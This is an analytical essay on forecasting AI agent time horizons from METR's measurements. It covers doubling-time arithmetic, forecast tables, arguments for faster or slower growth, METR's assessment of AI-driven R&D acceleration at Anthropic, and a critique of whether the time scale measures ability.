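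How long agents run is also a poor measure of the time they save. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 agent workdays per day, counting eight hours of running as a workday. Those workdays don't necessarily replace the same amount of human work, because agents may spend hours on work that fails or run experiments that nobody would have had time for. Such experiments could still be valuable, but their value can't be estimated from the wages of people who would never have done them.

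Saving time doesn't always save money either. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October. That would pay two people for an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR used for skilled labor in the NanoGPT contest. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, so the comparison is more relevant to its customers.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Today's agents are far better, so OpenAI's researchers are more likely to be right that AI helps them, though the survey doesn't measure how much time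 they save.

Agents can save a lot of time on individual tasks but speed up a whole research project only a little. If they halve the time for work that takes 30% of a researcher's week, the researcher saves 15% of the week. Results may still come no sooner if the project is waiting for computing power or for someone to decide what to try next. Agents may therefore be saving Google's researchers time on many tasks, even though Google found no significant overall acceleration.

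## Forecasting from the trend

To turn a horizon trend into a date, forecasters count the doublings between the current horizon and the one that interests them, then multiply by the doubling time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR's usual target is a time horizon of one working month, which it counts as 167 hours. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The target is 10.4 times that minimum, or 3.4 doublings away. Those doublings would take 12 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 24 months at the older one of seven. Counting from spring 2026, horizons would reach a month in spring 2027 or spring 2028, or sooner if Mythos Preview's true horizon was well above 16 hours.

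### Errors in the starting point and in the rate

Horizons on test tasks are probably too long for real work. If 16 hours is ten times too high, the real starting point is 1.6 hours and the target is another 3.3 doublings away. The table gives the wait in months for three targets:

| Target | From 16 h, doubling every 3.6 months | From 16 h, every 7 months | From 1.6 h, every 3.6 months | From 1.6 h, every 7 months |
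|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 h) | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |
| One working month (167 h) | 12 | 24 | 24 | 47 |
| One working year (2,000 h) | 25 | 49 | 37 | 72 |

At the faster rate, a starting point that is ten times too high delays any target by 12 months. An error in the rate lengthens the whole wait, so it causes a longer delay for more distant targets. It adds about 12 months for a one-month horizon and 24 months for a one-year horizon.

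Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend implied that in under a decade AI agents would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

That holds only if the error stays the same size. Naam argues that the gap between test tasks and real work is growing, which would make it an error in the rate. If horizons on tests double every *T* months and the gap doubles every *G* months, then horizons on real work double every *R* months, where

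1/R = 1/T − 1/G

If test horizons double every 3.6 months (*T*) and the gap between test and real horizons doubles every year, real horizons double every 5.1 months. If the gap doubles every six months, real horizons double every nine months and take five years to grow from 1.6 hours to a month. If the gap grows as fast as test horizons, real horizons don't grow.

As a rough check, the success rates OpenAI published for its own researchers' tasks imply a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. The gap with METR's tests would then be doubling about every 13 months. If the horizon kept doubling every five months from its October value of 2 hours 13 minutes, it would reach one month in mid-2029. This projection uses only two dates, and OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of work they delegated in between, so it mainly shows how much a modest difference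 in rate can matter.

### METR's forecast of 2025

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing one month. One was Ngo's description of a one-month AGI, which would outperform people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other was that new employees begin to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn a company's code and habits as a new employee does, then do work that requires that knowledge. The second reason is imprecise, because onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year according to the source they cite, and a one-year horizon is 3.6 doublings beyond a one-month horizon. They also noted that they were forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is less than a one-month AGI.

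Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a horizon of 167 hours was mid-2029. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.5 doublings, or a little over four years at 207 days each. The paper gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in one place and mid-2028 to mid-2031 in another. Using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they estimated about a 50% chance of reaching 167 hours between late 2026 and the end of 2027, but they had little confidence in that trend because it came from only seven models.

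The range comes from changing the data at random 10,000 times for each of several sources of error and recalculating the date each time. The changes affected which tasks, runs and models were included, how the tasks were weighted, and the human times. Each human time was changed independently, so most of those errors canceled out. The range would not reflect an error that affected all the long tasks in the same direction, such as leaving out the people who gave up.

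The analysis also left out whether the trend would change and whether it would hold for real work. Kwa and colleagues said that these two questions accounted for most of their uncertainty, so the two- or three-year range understated how wrong the date could be. Many readers missed this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people had taken the paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when the paper said little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

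The trend did change. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days, the best one in February 2026 would have been about 3 hours 10 minutes. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, a level the trend would have reached about 13 months later. Even the lower end of the estimate's interval, five hours, was above the trend.

### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

In late 2025, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on where the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Reaching 16 hours would take 2.6 doublings in about 13 months, so they expected faster growth than the trend of one doubling every seven months. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours by May 2026. METR could not have determined with its task suite at that time whether the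 model had reached 32.

Ajeya Cotra, who used an early version of the horizon idea in a 2020 report and now works at METR, made a similar forecast on January 14, 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

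About seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on March 5. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though both were unusually well specified. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might not be possible to measure them.

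Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every three and a half months gives roughly the new guess, so any error in the 12-hour figure carries over to it. Several of METR's alternative curves put Opus 4.6 at about eight hours, which would give 67 hours instead of 100. Cotra was right that the January forecast was too low, since Mythos Preview passed the forecast's 20th percentile with more than seven months to go, but there is much less evidence for the new guess.

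Cotra also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean much. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last, but a team might finish a month-long software project sooner by dividing it up. Most projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring very long tasks by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so if Cotra is right, it may struggle to find many tasks that are truly a month long.

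### Could growth keep speeding up?

If long projects can be split up, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without much improvement in the underlying model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

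This is one argument for growth that is faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues mention another, that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. AI 2027 assumed growth of this kind.

A simple version shortens each doubling by a fixed percentage. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to a limit:

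3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

If the horizon starts at 16 hours, a one-month horizon would arrive after 11 months instead of 12, so the shape of the curve hardly matters for near targets. A one-year horizon would arrive after 19 months instead of 25, and after three years the horizon would be infinite.

The shape of the trend matters much more for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that the project extrapolates the 80% horizon to somewhere between about 3 and 125 years. Starting from Mythos Preview's four hours, and with a steady 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach three working years in 38 months and 125 in 57. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would reach them in 24 and 29 months. A forecaster who expects doublings to shorten can be very unsure which horizon matters and still give a fairly narrow range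 of dates. Those dates depend mainly on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the point at which the horizon becomes infinite would move from three years away to six.

METR's data can't show whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its estimates of the doubling time since 2024 differed by more than that between two task suites, at 109 days on one and 89 on the other. So far there is no sign of steady shortening. If each doubling took 10% less time, a doubling time of 109 days in late 2025 should have fallen to about 76 a year later, but METR's November 2026 estimate was about 110. That estimate averages over models from different dates and comes from a new suite, so it could hide some recent acceleration.

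A single rise in the growth rate is easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise the growth rate once without causing further rises.

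After every impressive release, forecasters have to judge whether faster progress will continue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a recent jump by Anthropic. The company may have been catching up, or it may have trained an unusually large model, which would bring forward progress that it couldn't repeat at the same pace. Two other explanations would suggest that the acceleration will continue: AI may be learning general skills for long tasks, or it may be making researchers much more productive, though Todd doubts the latter. Todd also argues that one data point should barely change the estimated trend.

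### Could growth slow down?

The main argument for slower growth is that AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power so quickly. Fogelson and colleagues class the time horizon as a power law in computing power, *C*:

h = A × C^α

If computing power grows by a fixed percentage each year, the horizon does too. *METR Time Horizons* reports that Whitfill and colleagues found both had grown by a factor of three to four a year, which would make α about 1. If computing power then grew by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3.4, the horizon's doubling time would rise from about seven months to 16. The horizon would take about four and a half years, instead of two, to grow from 16 hours to a month.

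The historical match doesn't prove that computing power caused the growth. Companies also hired researchers and improved their methods over the same years, and anything else that grew three- to fourfold a year would match just as well.

The match also broke down after 2024, when horizons began growing about tenfold a year without a corresponding rise in the growth of computing power. Either α is now closer to 2, or something else, such as reinforcement learning, contributed a good deal. With an α of 1.8, the same slowdown in the growth of computing power would leave horizons doubling every eight or nine months, only a little slower than the old trend.

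*METR Time Horizons* projects that computing power will keep growing rapidly until about 2030, after which continuing that growth would cost trillions of dollars. By then, a horizon that starts at 16 hours would already be longer than one month at either rate in the first table. A slowdown in 2030 would therefore mostly affect forecasts of much longer horizons, or forecasts that start from a much shorter one.

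The post also predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning used up its easy gains. That slowdown would come early enough to affect the one-month date, but it wouldn't undo earlier progress. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months. Closing that gap at the slower rate would take another two years.

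### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Four METR researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true pace was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

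The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

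METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A doubled rate is 100% more progress per year, so AI would account for 80 percentage points of the increase and other causes for 20. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which counts against one of Todd's explanations. The share due to AI is much less certain than that finding. METR's researchers were told that AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

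In July, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate AI's contribution from public information. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, the pace of progress wouldn't necessarily double, since researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

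Forecasts of this effect have also tended to be too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors). Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* said that six-month horizons would probably be enough for AI companies to double the pace of their research, and that models would have them in early 2028 if the fast growth continued. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled more than a year before that date, with models whose measured horizons were far shorter than six months.

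The same blog post puts METR's finding several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The comparison uses research speed, not time horizons, so it doesn't show that horizons have followed the scenario's curve. According to Mother Jones, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said in November that the "intelligence explosion" would be happening in 2027 after all.

Other evidence points to a smaller change. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to the AECI, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. METR's time horizons, which cover public models from all developers, don't show a second acceleration after October 2025. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. The estimate for Anthropic was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included and 1.9 with them. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that only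 Mythos Preview stood out from a steady trend.

### What METR could not publish

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. The removed material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways, and even the people who had seen it were unsure how to fit it together.

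In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

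METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free, and its future access depends on the company's goodwill. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed all this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. These facts matter because readers have to take so much of METR's estimate on trust, but they aren't evidence that the estimate is wrong.

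Forecasts depend most on whether the rate will keep rising. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it isn't confident in its current view. In a summary that uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. It may also be overestimating the acceleration, because the AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

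A forecaster should therefore treat a further speedup as a real possibility, but not add it to the trend automatically. If horizons began to double every 1.8 months instead of 3.6, they would take six months to grow from 16 hours to a month. But the 3.6-month figure already includes some of AI's contribution to research, so halving the figure because of METR's report would count that part twice.

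In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

### Does "exponential" describe AI or the scale?

All these forecasts treat equal steps on a scale as equal amounts of progress. In the essay on AI's missing y-axis, Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. A thermometer has it, because one degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a mathematics test doesn't. Someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but nobody would call them 50% better.

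On METR's suite, a model's horizon doubles with each rise of about six percentage points in its total score. Lewis suggests that this relationship is exponential because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. Recalling the answer to a multiplication takes an adult a second, while an exam question for PhD students in mathematics might take the same adult weeks. If so, an AI that improves at a constant rate will appear to improve exponentially when its progress is measured in human time.

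Lewis then points out that if hours were literal units of ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On METR's newer figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes. The 719-minute figure is noisy, and at 80% success the gain is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But Lewis replies that the same thing happens with any exponential, since each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones put together.

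A stronger objection, which Lewis also considers, is that employers pay for hours, so an agent that can do jobs twice as long may be twice as useful, regardless of how its intelligence has changed. Lewis answers that usefulness has followed horizons only loosely. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, the measured effect of AI on software developers in METR's trials went from roughly a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, with many caveats. This answer is reasonable but limited, because the trials measured how much AI helped developers with their own work, and an agent that takes over whole jobs could be worth much more.

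Fogelson and colleagues show that the right scale can depend on the user. One software engineer checks an agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch. The success rate can't rise above 100%, so better models eventually make little difference to this engineer. Another wants the longest job that an agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of that job has no upper limit. Progress in the same models would seem to be leveling off to the first engineer but still rapid to the second.

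Changing the scale doesn't remove the acceleration of 2024, because METR's raw scores also began to rise faster around then. Lewis thinks the task suite may be the cause. About a quarter of its tasks are very short SWAA tasks. Most of the rest are HCAST tasks with many steps, where small improvements at each step compound. Scores would rise faster once models had mastered the short tasks, even if the models were improving at a constant rate.

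This may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it. GPT-4 had a horizon of five minutes in March 2023, well beyond the SWAA tasks. Horizons doubled about every seven months from GPT-4 to o1 in December 2024, and about every four months from o1 to Opus 4.5 a year later. Both periods come after the switch between the two kinds of task, so the switch alone can't explain the faster doubling.

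Lewis's argument weakens claims about speed more than forecasts of dates. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic compares the slope of the AECI index before and after October 2025, and it means "twice as fast" only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the index. A forecast that horizons will reach 167 hours in 2027 or 2028 doesn't need that assumption, because it concerns only the horizon. Lewis accepts such forecasts but objects that choosing the threshold is still the hard part. Someone still has to show that an AI with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks could do what people expect of it.
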